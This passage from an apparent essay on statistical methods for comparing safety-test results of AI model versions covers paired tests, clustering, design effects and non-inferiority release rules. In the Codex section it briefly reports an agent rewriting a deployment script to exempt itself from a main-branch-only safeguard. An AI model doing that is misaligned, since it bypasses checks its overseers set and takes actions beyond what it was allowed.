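| | Overlap unknown (unpaired) | 11 failures shared | 1 failure shared |
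|---|---|---|---|
| Only the candidate failed (b) | – | 7 | 17 |
| Only the incumbent failed (c) | – | 1 | 11 |
| Difference in harm rates | +1.5 points | +1.5 points | +1.5 points |
| Standard error | 1.34 points | 0.70 points | 1.32 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.1 to +4.1 | +0.1 to +2.9 | −1.1 to +4.1 |
| Two-sided p-value, normal approximation or paired t-test | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Two-sided p-value, exact McNemar test | – | 0.07 | 0.34 |

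When the versions share most of their failures, pairing nearly halves the standard error. The developer would need about 3.6 times as many items to get the same precision from separate sets. Pairing barely reduces the standard error when the versions mostly fail on different items. If they had no failures in common, the paired standard error would be 1.37 points, slightly more than the unpaired one.

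The two paired p-values in the middle column fall on opposite sides of 0.05. The t-test relies on an approximation that is poor with only eight disagreements, so the exact test's value of 0.07 is more reliable. A developer testing only for deterioration could use the one-sided exact test, which gives 0.035, provided it chose that test in advance. With totals of 12 and 18 failures, the exact two-sided p-value can range from 0.03, if the versions share all 12 of the incumbent's failures, to 0.36, if they share none.

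Sometimes the totals are enough to show a difference, even without knowing how many tasks were flagged for both versions. In OpenAI's Codex test, Sol drew 73 serious flags and Astra 34. If no task drew a serious flag for both versions, the McNemar statistic is (73 − 34)²/107, or 14.2. If Sol drew a serious flag on every task where Astra did, the statistic is 39. Both values are far above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so OpenAI's claim of an improvement does not depend on the missing counts, as long as the tasks are independent.

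The overlap matters more for OpenAI's confirmation policy, which was associated with a fall in Astra's harmful outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0%. If OpenAI ran the same tasks in both settings and the verdict changed on only 1% of them, about 2,400 tasks would make this fall significant. Unpaired results would need about 15,000 tasks in each setting.

A company could also let readers do the paired calculation without releasing any item-level results. Miller gives the formula

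paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the two versions' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores across items. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

Suppose Anthropic's ± values are standard errors and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5 answered the same requests about disordered eating. If the correlation between their scores were 0.5, the gap between them would be 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.9, with a p-value of about 0.01. Miller wrote the paper at Anthropic and recommended publishing paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations, but the company's September 2026 card includes none of them.

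The correlation depends partly on how many times each version answers each item. Miller shows that pairing removes only the variation that comes from some items being harder than others for both versions. The randomness in each version's answers remains, because it is independent of the other's. Suppose 40 of the 400 items are dangerous. On each of these, the incumbent fails 30% of the time and the candidate 45%, and neither ever fails on the rest. The expected totals are again 12 and 18. With one answer per item, pairing would reduce the standard error from 1.34 points to about 1.09. With ten answers per item, it would reduce the standard error from 0.88 points to 0.41. Repetition and pairing therefore work better together than either does alone, as long as the same items are hard for both versions.

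### Detecting a degraded language model

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested this method on changes meant to make models cheaper to run, such as quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. The quantised model should behave like the original, but it often performs slightly worse, and engineers usually judge the loss by comparing average scores.

Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They measured correct answers rather than harmful ones. They began with four changes that in theory should not affect the model's output: running the model a second time, using different serving software, using one processor instead of eight, and using an older type of processor.

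Even with random word choice switched off, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the verdicts changed. This happened because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. In the simple rerun, 163 answers went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right, and all but three of these changes were on the set of hard mathematics problems. None of the four variants showed a significant decline.

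The next table gives results for some of the compressed models. "Lost" counts the questions that only the original answered correctly, and "gained" counts those that only the compressed model answered correctly. The p-values are from one-sided tests on all the benchmarks pooled together.

| Model and change | Lost | Gained | Fall in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 points | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
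| Llama 8B, 8-bit working memory | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit working memory | 453 | 395 | 0.29 points | 0.025 |

With pairing, the fall of 0.79 points has a standard error of 0.19 points and a one-sided p-value of 0.00002. Treating the two scores as independent raises the standard error to about 0.44 points and the p-value to about 0.04. An engineer with only the averages would therefore have had a borderline result instead of a clear one.

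The FP8 model in the third row changed almost as many verdicts, but the losses and gains balanced. Earlier researchers had proposed treating a model as degraded if more than 5% of its verdicts changed. That rule would have classed the FP8 model as degraded, even though the model was no less accurate than the original. Another rule of thumb treats a fall in accuracy of up to 2 points as negligible. Under that rule, both models with 8-bit working memory, and the 4-bit Llama 8B, would have been judged acceptable too.

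The evidence for the 70B model's fall of 0.29 points is much weaker than the evidence for the other two falls in the table. Kübler and colleagues combined the benchmarks in three ways and flagged a model if any of the three gave a p-value below 0.05. For this model the p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. The same rule flags a version of Llama 8B with 8-bit weights, whose accuracy fell by only 0.11 points and whose pooled p-value was 0.21. The rule guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 15%, not 5%, although their simulations suggest that the real rate is lower. A p-value of 0.025 is also weaker evidence when it is one of 17 comparisons.

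A safety test is unlikely to match this sensitivity with the same number of items. The Llama 8B model answered fewer than half the questions correctly, so many verdicts could change in either direction. The comparison with 8-bit working memory was based on 2,283 disagreements, while the invented safety test with mostly shared failures had only eight.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose verdicts are unlikely to change, since only disagreements affect the test. They ran the original model ten times on one benchmark with some randomness, and its result never varied on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. Removing these nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements with two compressed models. This is a sensible way to shorten testing when comparing lightly compressed copies of one model.

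Dropping the items that the incumbent always handles safely is riskier when the new version was trained differently, because a new weakness would appear on those items and the developer would not see it.

### Checkpoints and training methods

Diebold wrote his 2012 paper partly to complain about how other economists used his test, which he describes as "a test for comparing forecasts, not models". A forecasting model has parameters, such as the effect of unemployment on inflation, that the forecaster must estimate from past data. A good model with badly estimated parameters can forecast worse than a crude one, so the better forecast need not come from the better model.

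Economists who want to test the models themselves have to allow for error in the estimated parameters. Kenneth West (1996) and Todd Clark and Michael McCracken (2001) worked out how this error affects the test. The effect depends on, among other things, how the forecaster estimates the parameters and whether one model is a special case of the other. Diebold objects to comparing models this way because holding back data to test forecasts wastes information that a direct comparison of the models would use. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) reply that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to surveys and other judgmental forecasts, because such data are scarce.

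These corrections are unnecessary when a developer compares two finished versions of a language model. Each version is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the numerical weights that the model learned in training. The weights stay fixed during the test, and the developer estimates only the harm rates of these two particular sets of weights.

Diebold's warning still has a counterpart. Suppose a developer adds new safety examples to the training data and the resulting checkpoint has a significantly lower harm rate. The developer has good evidence that this checkpoint is safer than the old one on items like those tested, but not that the new examples made it safer. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the data, so a second run with the same method would produce a different checkpoint with a somewhat different harm rate.

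More test items do not help with this problem. If repeated runs of one training method give harm rates around 3%, with a standard deviation of half a point, two checkpoints from that method would typically differ by about 0.7 points. A test with 100,000 independent items would estimate the difference with a standard error of less than 0.08 points, so the result would be highly significant. The difference would be real, but the developer would be wrong to credit it to the method. To compare methods, the developer has to train several checkpoints with each and treat the training run, not the item, as the unit of analysis, which is expensive for a frontier model.

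Economists can compare methods more easily. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, include the estimation procedure in their test, so they compare two complete ways of producing a forecast. If a forecaster re-estimates both models every month on the latest ten years of data, the record reflects many estimates. McCracken (2019), in a note also called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, found that Giacomini and White's test of average accuracy is not valid when the forecaster estimates the parameters only once. The chance error in that one estimate then affects every forecast, and a longer record never averages it out. A developer who trains one checkpoint with each method has the same problem.

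For a release decision, the checkpoint is usually the right thing to test, because it is what users will get. But the result also depends on the software that runs it. When Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama 70B, its accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. They spot-checked the same weights with other serving software, found a much smaller drop, and concluded that the first program probably had a bug. The paired test correctly detected that the system as a whole had failed, but it could not identify the faulty part.

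### Regressions confined to one topic or language

A candidate can be safer on average and still be worse for some users. The Diebold–Mariano test compares the average performance of two forecasts. Giacomini and White's main innovation, which addresses this kind of problem, is a conditional test that checks whether information available beforehand predicts which forecast will be better. For example, one forecasting model might do better in recessions and the other in normal times.

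In a safety test, the information available beforehand could be a label for each item's language or topic. The null hypothesis is that the average loss differential is zero in every language or topic group, not just overall. Diebold describes a simple way to do this kind of analysis, which is to regress the loss differentials on the labels and test whether the labels explain them. If the groups don't overlap and the verdicts are yes or no, Giacomini and White's statistic is the sum of the groups' McNemar statistics, with as many degrees of freedom as there are groups.

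In the earlier example, the candidate alone failed 17 items and the incumbent alone failed 11. Suppose 300 of the test items are in English and 100 are in Swahili.

| | Items | Only the candidate failed | Only the incumbent failed | Difference in harm rates | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 | 5 | 10 | −1.7 points | 1.67 |
| Swahili | 100 | 12 | 1 | +11.0 points | 9.31 |
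| All | 400 | 17 | 11 | +1.5 points | 1.29 |

The overall statistic of 1.29 gives a p-value of 0.26, so the change is not significant on the ordinary test. The conditional statistic of 11.0, with two degrees of freedom, gives a p-value of 0.004. Thirteen disagreements in Swahili are too few for the approximation to be reliable, but the exact McNemar test for Swahili alone gives a p-value of 0.003. The candidate has probably become much worse in Swahili, and the apparent improvement in English could easily be chance.

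Using many groups weakens the test. Anthropic's single harmful requests cover 16 policy areas, and a conditional test across all of them would need a total above 26.3 to reach significance. If one area had a statistic of 9.3 and the other 15 each had 1, the average expected by chance, the total would be 24.3 and the test would miss the problem. The test works better with a few groups chosen for a reason, such as languages that were rare in the training data.

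The developer also has to choose the groups before seeing the results. Anthropic reported that most of Fable 5.1's extra failures relative to Opus 5 involved illegal substances. That pattern is worth investigating, but if Anthropic noticed it only by looking through 16 areas, the usual p-value for that area would overstate the evidence, because at least one of many groups is likely to look extreme by chance. A new set of requests about illegal substances would provide a fair test.

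Giacomini and White also propose that, if the conditional test rejects equality, the forecaster use the same information to predict which method will do better next time and choose that one. A developer could likewise release the candidate for English and keep the incumbent for Swahili until it fixes the problem. OpenAI showed that running two versions at once is practical when it served one version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and another in Codex.

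## When test items are not independent

A test of 400 items provides less evidence than its size suggests if the items come in clusters, which are groups of items with positively correlated results. The standard errors calculated so far do not account for clusters, and safety tests have several likely sources of them.

Anthropic sends its single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. If a request succeeds in French, it probably has a better than average chance of succeeding in Russian. For longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. The influence-operations test draws ten conversations from each of 16 such scenarios. If a persona's cover story works on a model in one conversation, it will probably work in several of the ten.

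Attack prompts can share a template. OpenAI generated its static jailbreak prompts with attacker models such as GPT-Red, and prompts from one attacker are likely to reuse the same tricks. A version that has learned to resist one trick may therefore refuse many of the prompts.

Repeated answers to one item also form a cluster. Apollo Research ran a simulated research task 10,000 times on GPT-6 Astra. Those runs measure Astra's behaviour in that task very precisely, but they are weak evidence about how it behaves in other tasks.

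### The design effect

Suppose a test has k clusters of m items each, for a total of n = km items. Let σ² be the variance of a single result, and let ρ be the correlation between two results from the same cluster. Results from different clusters are independent.

1. The m results in one cluster have a sum with variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The first term comes from the individual results. The second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of results, each with covariance ρσ².
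2. This simplifies to mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The sum over all k clusters has k times that variance.
3. The average is the total divided by n, so its variance is the total's variance divided by n². The result is (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the items were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent items that would contain the same information.

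In Anthropic's influence-operations test, m is 10 and k is 16. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 160 conversations provide about as much information as 43 independent ones. Anthropic does not publish ρ, so the table shows a range of values. The last column assumes that a version responds appropriately in 80% of conversations.

| Correlation within a scenario (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations | 95% half-width |
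|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 160 | ±6.2 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 84 | ±8.5 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 43 | ±11.9 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 29 | ±14.5 points |
| 1 | 10.0 | 16 | ±19.6 points |

Running more conversations on the same scenarios soon stops helping. With k = 16 scenarios and ρ = 0.3, Anthropic's conversations can't be worth more than k/ρ, or 53, independent ones, and 100 conversations per scenario would already be worth 52. If Anthropic instead kept the total at 160 conversations but used 32 scenarios with five conversations each, they would be worth 73.

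A ρ of 0.3 is plausible. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests, and we can estimate ρ roughly from their ratios.

| Test | What a cluster contains | Average items per cluster | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 16 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
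| MGSM | Translations of one maths problem | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

DROP and RACE-H both test reading comprehension, but their correlations differ widely, so an evaluator can't safely take a value of ρ from a similar-looking test. These correlations are also based on whether a single model's answers were correct, so they may not apply to the difference in harmful answers between two versions.

For a difference between versions, the relevant ρ is the correlation between loss differentials. A scenario that is equally hard for both versions raises the correlation within each version's results, but subtracting one version's losses from the other's removes that shared difficulty. The differentials are still correlated if the candidate has become better or worse at the scenario as a whole.

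### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator who has the item-level results can calculate the standard error without guessing ρ. Miller's formula for a paired comparison starts by subtracting the average loss differential from each item's differential. The evaluator adds up the results within each cluster, calls the sum for the first cluster D₁, and so on, and then calculates

clustered paired standard error = √(D₁² + D₂² + … + D_k²) / n.

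Squaring a cluster's sum includes the product of every pair of items in the cluster. These products play the same role as the covariances between nearby months in the Diebold–Mariano test. If every cluster has only one item, the formula gives the ordinary paired standard error, apart from a negligible difference between n and n − 1.

In the earlier invented example, the candidate alone failed seven of 400 items and the incumbent alone failed one. The difference was 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.70. Suppose the 400 items are really 80 prompts in five languages each, and five of the candidate's seven failures are translations of one prompt. The candidate's other two failures and the incumbent's one come from three different prompts. The clustered standard error is then 1.31 points, nearly twice as large. The difference is now 1.1 standard errors instead of 2.1, and the p-value rises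 from 0.03 to about 0.25. The candidate may have trouble with one prompt rather than a general weakness.

A similar check is possible for Anthropic's single harmful requests, on which Claude Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5. The earlier estimate of ten standard errors assumed about 27,000 independent answers from Fable 5.1. If Anthropic translated each prompt into all seven languages, these answers came from about 3,900 prompts. In the worst case, the answers to a given prompt get the same verdict in all seven languages, so each version has only about 3,900 independent results. The gap of 1.67 points would still be about 3.5 standard errors, so dependence between translations probably does not explain the decline.

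Clustering by prompt might also explain the strangely large ± of 0.73 on Fable 5.1's overall rate, which corresponds to about 3,600 independent answers, close to a seventh of the number for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic may have treated each prompt's seven translations as one result for this figure only. But this is a guess, because the ± for Fable 5.1's answers about disordered eating is not widened this way.

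### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model represents the clusters explicitly. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, uses one mainly to compare more than two language models at once. The equation, with simplified symbols, is

score = μ + α + u + q + ε,

where μ is the overall average and α is the amount by which a particular version differs from it. The term u is the difficulty of the cluster, q is the difficulty of the item within its cluster, and ε is the remaining noise. The analyst estimates α for each version, but treats u and q as random draws and estimates only their variances. These variances show how much of the variation comes from clusters and how much from individual items. The model can also handle clusters of unequal size.

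Mandujano Reyes tried the method on six small open language models that had answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. A statistical model with a term for subject but none for the individual question gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two language models. Adding the question term reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from an ordinary paired test.

The subject-only model lost the benefit of pairing because ε was its only term that could capture the difficulty of a question. It therefore treated a hard question's effect on each language model as separate random error, as if the language models had answered different questions. The subject term did not restore the benefit, because subject difficulty is the same for both language models and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

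Because u and q both cancel out of the difference between versions, leaving only independent noise, the full equation assumes that the candidate's advantage or disadvantage is the same in every cluster. In the invented example, where five failures are translations of one prompt, it would give a standard error near 0.70 instead of 1.31. To let the difference vary between clusters, the analyst has to add another random term for each combination of version and cluster. Miller's formula doesn't need this term because it works directly on the differences.

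Fitting the model can also fail without an obvious warning. When Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model to weakly clustered yes-or-no data, the software estimated the cluster variance as zero and so reported no clustering at all. He switched to Miller's formula for a simulation with 250 clusters and three settings:

| Items per cluster | Clusters' share of the variance in underlying difficulty | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
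|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 8 to 24 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The shares in the middle column describe an underlying scale of difficulty. Converting that scale to right or wrong answers weakens the correlation, so the shares are not values of ρ. The ratios imply values of ρ between about 0.1 and 0.2, which still made the ordinary standard error 30% to 50% too small.

For yes-or-no verdicts, an alternative is a generalized linear mixed model, which applies the same idea to the probability of each verdict. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's February announcement, presents this approach. In NIST's comparison on a difficult science test, it gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which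 the analyst can check. For a release decision with thousands of items and many clusters, Miller's formula is the safer default.

### Tests with few clusters

Miller's formula is less reliable when there are few clusters, because it estimates the variation between clusters from a small sample. With 16 equal scenarios and no true difference, the formula with the usual cut-off of 1.96 would give a false positive about 8% of the time instead of 5%. With five scenarios, the rate would be about 15%. These figures assume that the scenario averages roughly follow a normal distribution. The formula can be even less reliable if one scenario produces most of the failures.

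The simplest remedy is to reduce each scenario to one number. For the influence-operations test, Anthropic could calculate each version's average in every scenario, subtract one from the other, and run a paired t-test on the 16 differences. Pairing by scenario suits this test because the versions share scenarios but not exact conversations, since the simulated user reacts to the model's replies. The t-test has 15 degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 2.13. If ρ is 0.3, using this cut-off increases the half-width for a single version's rate of 80% from 11.9 points to 13.0. Mixed models have their own small-sample corrections, Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger, which adjust the degrees of freedom.

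A permutation test can also work with whole clusters if the evaluator swaps the two versions' results one scenario at a time rather than one item at a time. With 16 scenarios there are 65,536 possible patterns of swaps, which is plenty. With five there are only 32, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and the test cannot reach significance at the 5% level.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a test of this type at OpenAI. They compared two ways of forecasting how often a new model would misbehave after release, across nine categories of disallowed content. The forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of conversations, but the test used only nine differences, one per category, which allow 512 patterns. With the forecasts made before the release, the one-sided p-value was 0.13 (69 of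 512 patterns). It fell to 0.006 (3 of 512) after the team made its simulation more realistic, then rose to 0.047 (24 of 512) after the team corrected an error in the rival method's forecasts. By then the team had already seen the real outcomes, and it warns against treating the corrected result as confirmatory.

None of these methods adds information. They widen the interval to an honest size, and only more scenarios can narrow it again.

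### More runs or new items

For repeated answers to independent items, the variance of a version's harm rate is

(V + W/K) / n,

where n is the number of items and K is the number of answers per item. V is the item-to-item variance and W is the average run-to-run variance, the two parts into which Miller splits the variance of a score. More runs shrink only W/K, while new items shrink everything.

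The balance between V and W can vary greatly even when the harm rate is the same. If every item has a 3% chance of producing a harmful answer, V is zero and running each item ten times is as good as having ten times as many items. If 3% of items always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do, W is zero and rerunning the test adds no information. NIST found a milder contrast between two sets of reasoning problems. The language models it tested scored about 83% on both, but they were less consistent from run to run on individual questions about logical fallacies than on questions about tables. Extra runs would therefore remove more of the noise in the fallacy test.

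In the earlier example, 40 of 400 items are dangerous and the incumbent fails each dangerous item 30% of the time. This is an intermediate case, with V = 0.0081 and W = 0.021. The table gives the standard error of the incumbent's 3% harm rate for new items of the same kind and for these 400 items alone.

| Answers per item | Total answers | Standard error for new items | Standard error for these 400 items |
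|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.85 points | 0.72 points |
| 2 | 800 | 0.68 points | 0.51 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.55 points | 0.32 points |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.50 points | 0.23 points |
| 100 | 40,000 | 0.46 points | 0.07 points |

For new items, the first five runs give most of the benefit of repeating the test, and no number of runs can bring the standard error below 0.45 points. Running 4,000 different items once each would produce as many answers as running 400 items ten times, with a standard error of 0.27 points.

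For the same number of answers, adding new items is always at least as good as running existing items more times, but new items usually cost more because someone has to write and check them. If a new item costs C and an additional answer costs c, the most economical number of runs per item is about √((W/V) × (C/c)). In this example, that is 16 runs if an item costs 100 times as much as an answer.

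Repeated answers to the same item are misleading when an evaluator counts them as separate items. Miller warns against calculating one standard error across all n × K answers. The evaluator should average the answers to each item first, or treat the item as a cluster. Anthropic's ± for Opus 5 on single harmful requests may have this problem, because it probably counts answers with and without thinking as separate items. If these were the same prompts answered twice, the second set was only partly new evidence. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two answers, the correct ± would be about 22% larger.

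A developer might also try to remove run-to-run noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. Miller advises against this unless users will get the model at that setting. His example is a true-or-false test in which the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At normal temperature, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At zero temperature, the model always gives its likelier answer, so W falls to 0 but V rises to 1/4. The total for one answer is still 1/4, and extra runs can no longer reduce it.

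### The fixed test and the wider population

The last two columns of the table correspond to NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Only W/K contributes to the variance for a fixed set of items, while both W/K and V contribute when the result is generalized to the wider population of items.

Sometimes a developer needs to know how a model performs on the fixed set itself. OpenAI, for example, checks new models against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier periods. Attackers may already know those jailbreaks, so a developer has good reason to test whether the candidate resists them specifically, and enough repeated runs can measure this almost perfectly. In most other safety tests, the items represent requests that users have yet to send, so the wider interval is appropriate. A developer that repeats a fixed test many times and reports the narrow interval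 as evidence about general behaviour will be overconfident.

Anthropic could use the influence-operations test to estimate how a version would do in new conversations from the same 16 scenarios, or in conversations from new scenarios. With an 80% rate and a ρ of 0.3, the interval is about ±5 points for the same scenarios and ±13 for new ones, using the t cut-off. The narrower interval would be enough if the 16 scenarios covered every kind of influence operation that concerned Anthropic, but that is unlikely because influence campaigns vary so much.

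Anthropic chose its 16 policy areas because its usage policy covers them, rather than drawing them at random from a larger collection. An interval for the average across those areas therefore doesn't have to allow for other areas Anthropic might have chosen, but it should still allow for clusters of related prompts within each area.

### OpenAI's coding-task comparison

OpenAI's Codex test has far more items than the other examples, but clustering could still make one of its results less convincing. Astra drew 34 serious flags on the 54,218 tasks (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73 (0.135%). If the tasks are independent and no task drew a flag for both versions, the earlier McNemar statistic of 14.2 applies. Its square root gives a difference of 3.8 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.0002. The difference stops being significant at the 5% level once the design effect passes 3.7. With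 a design effect of 4, for example, the standard error doubles, so the difference is 1.9 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.06.

For rare events like these, a design effect of 4 is what would result if flags came in groups of four, so that Sol's 73 flags represented about 18 separate incidents and Astra's 34 represented eight or nine. Some grouping is plausible, because tasks from the same code repository could run into the same safeguard. In one flagged task, for example, Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception to a safeguard that allowed deployment only from a project's main branch. The design effect would be 4 with an average of 31 tasks per repository and a ρ of 0.1, or with an average of 301 and a ρ of 0.01. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks share a repository or an employee.

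Pairing could offset the loss. If Sol was also flagged on all 34 tasks where Astra was flagged, the difference would be 6.2 standard errors with independent tasks and 3.1 with a design effect of 4. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the overlap in flagged tasks and the clustering of tasks, neither of which OpenAI has published.

Clustering hardly matters for less serious flags because they are so common. Astra drew a flag at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of tasks and Sol on 19.46%. The difference is 26 standard errors even without pairing, and it would take a design effect of about 175 to make it nonsignificant. The evidence that Astra misbehaves in minor ways less often than Sol is therefore much stronger than the evidence about severe misbehaviour.

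Whether clustering matters depends on the population the result is meant to describe. If OpenAI drew the tasks at random from a much larger pool of past work, they are independent evidence about that pool, even if many tasks in it are related. The difference of 3.8 standard errors is then correct for past traffic. But OpenAI wants to predict how Astra will behave when employees have new projects, so it must allow for differences between projects and over time.

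Williams and colleagues found signs of such variation in ChatGPT conversations, although they calculated their error bars as if the conversations were independent. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may have caused some of this variation. A paired test such as the Codex one removes the effect of traffic changes that affect both versions equally, so the gap between versions could vary less from week to week.

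OpenAI could resolve much of this with data it already has by applying Miller's paired formula twice, first with repositories as clusters and then with employees. It could also rerun only the flagged tasks to learn whether to repeat the whole test or collect new tasks. If few were flagged again, most of the noise would come from variation between runs, and repeating all 54,218 tasks would be almost as informative as collecting new ones. If most were flagged again, OpenAI would need new tasks.

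## Finding no regression and showing that there is none

Once a developer has a valid interval for the difference between two versions, it needs a rule for deciding whether to release the candidate. System cards describe some declines as "not statistically significant" or "within the margin of error", which suggests that the developer releases the candidate unless the test shows that it is worse. A developer could instead require the test to show that the candidate is not much worse. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same data.

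### Three release rules

Let d̂ be the candidate's estimated harm rate minus the incumbent's, and let SE be the standard error of that difference. M is the non-inferiority margin, which the developer fixes before the test. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, distinguish three rules, which in this notation are:

- **Point estimate:** release if d̂ ≤ M.
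- **No detected harm:** release if d̂ − z × SE ≤ M.
- **Non-inferiority:** release if d̂ + z × SE ≤ M.

For one-sided tests at the 5% level, z is 1.645. The no-detected-harm rule blocks a candidate only if the lower confidence bound for the worsening is above the margin, M. When M is zero, this means releasing the candidate unless the regression is statistically significant. The non-inferiority rule allows release only if the upper bound is no higher than M.

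For a given estimate, more noise therefore makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder. In the earlier example of 12 harmful answers against 18, the difference is 1.5 points. The unpaired standard error is 1.34 points, which puts the lower bound at −0.7, so the candidate passes the no-detected-harm rule with a margin of zero. If the versions shared 11 failures, the paired standard error would be 0.70 points and the lower bound +0.3, so the candidate would fail the same rule. A developer could get that candidate released by ignoring the pairing.

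The non-inferiority rule reverses this incentive. With a margin of 3 points, the candidate fails under the unpaired analysis, where the upper bound is 3.7 points, and passes under the paired one, where it is 2.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which the candidate is truly 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The no-detected-harm rule releases this candidate 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule 0.08% of the time. The table extends their calculation to other standard errors and to a candidate that is exactly as safe as the incumbent.

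| Standard error | No detected harm, 20 points worse | Non-inferiority, 20 points worse | No detected harm, unchanged | Non-inferiority, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 9% | under 0.001% | 99.6% | 26% |
| 10 points | 56% | 0.08% | 98% | 13% |
| 20 points | 81% | 0.8% | 97% | 8% |

As the noise grows, the decision depends less on the candidate's true quality. The share of candidates released approaches 95% under the no-detected-harm rule, 5% under the non-inferiority rule, and 50% under the point-estimate rule. The gap between the first two can be wider when there are many separate groups of items. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a no-detected-harm rule released a harmful candidate 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority rule.

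### A five-point fall in child safety

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in longer conversations about child safety. On the bare programming interface, the model behaved appropriately in 84% of them (± 6), compared with 89% (± 5) for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes the results as "within the margin of error" of those for recently released models.

If each ± is a 95% half-width, as other figures in the same card suggest, the two results correspond to roughly 150 independent conversations each. The half-width of the difference is √(6² + 5²), or 7.8 points. The appropriate rate therefore changed by −5 points, with a 95% interval from about −13 to +3. (If each ± is one standard error, the interval runs from −20 to +10.)

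The two-sided p-value is 0.21, so Anthropic is right that the test did not detect a regression. But the data do not show that Fable 5.1 is as safe as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 behaved inappropriately in 11% of conversations, and a worsening of 13 points would more than double that rate. With a margin of zero, Fable 5.1 would fail the point-estimate rule and pass the no-detected-harm rule. It would pass the non-inferiority rule only if Anthropic had agreed in advance to accept a worsening of about 11.6 points.

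Fable 5.1 also scored below Claude Opus 5 (86%), Claude Sonnet 5 (88%) and Claude Fable 5 (88%). The four comparisons all go in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be, because they all use the same result for Fable 5.1. An unlucky set of conversations for that model would make it look worse than every other model at once.

Anthropic's reviewers report that in some of the failed conversations, the model accepted a user's academic or protective purpose and gave specific information about grooming tactics. Anthropic argues that protective literature already contains this level of detail. The problem also largely disappeared on claude.ai, where Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in every test conversation. These are reasons to accept a wider margin, but they do not make the rise in the failure rate less likely to be real.

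The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's regression on hateful requests combining text and images "is not statistically significant". Suppose the older model had failed on 2% of 200 such requests and the newer one on 5% of another 200. The p-value would be 0.10, so the statement would be true, but the upper bound on the worsening would be 6 points. With 2,000 requests per model, the same rates would differ significantly. OpenAI could make the statement informative by adding how large a worsening its data can rule out.

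### Non-inferiority and equivalence in drug trials

Medical researchers face this problem when they compare a new treatment with one that already works. The new treatment may have fewer side effects or be easier to take, so it can be worth having even if it is no more effective. Such trials aim to show that the new treatment's efficacy is not "unacceptably worse" than the standard one's (Fleming, 2007).

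A non-inferiority trial changes the null hypothesis from "no difference" to "the new treatment is worse by at least M". The researchers must collect enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. If the trial is too small to provide that evidence, they cannot claim non-inferiority.

An equivalence trial asks for more, because the difference has to be small in both directions. The usual method is two one-sided tests:

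1. Test the hypothesis that the new version is worse by M or more.
2. Test the hypothesis that it is better by M or more.
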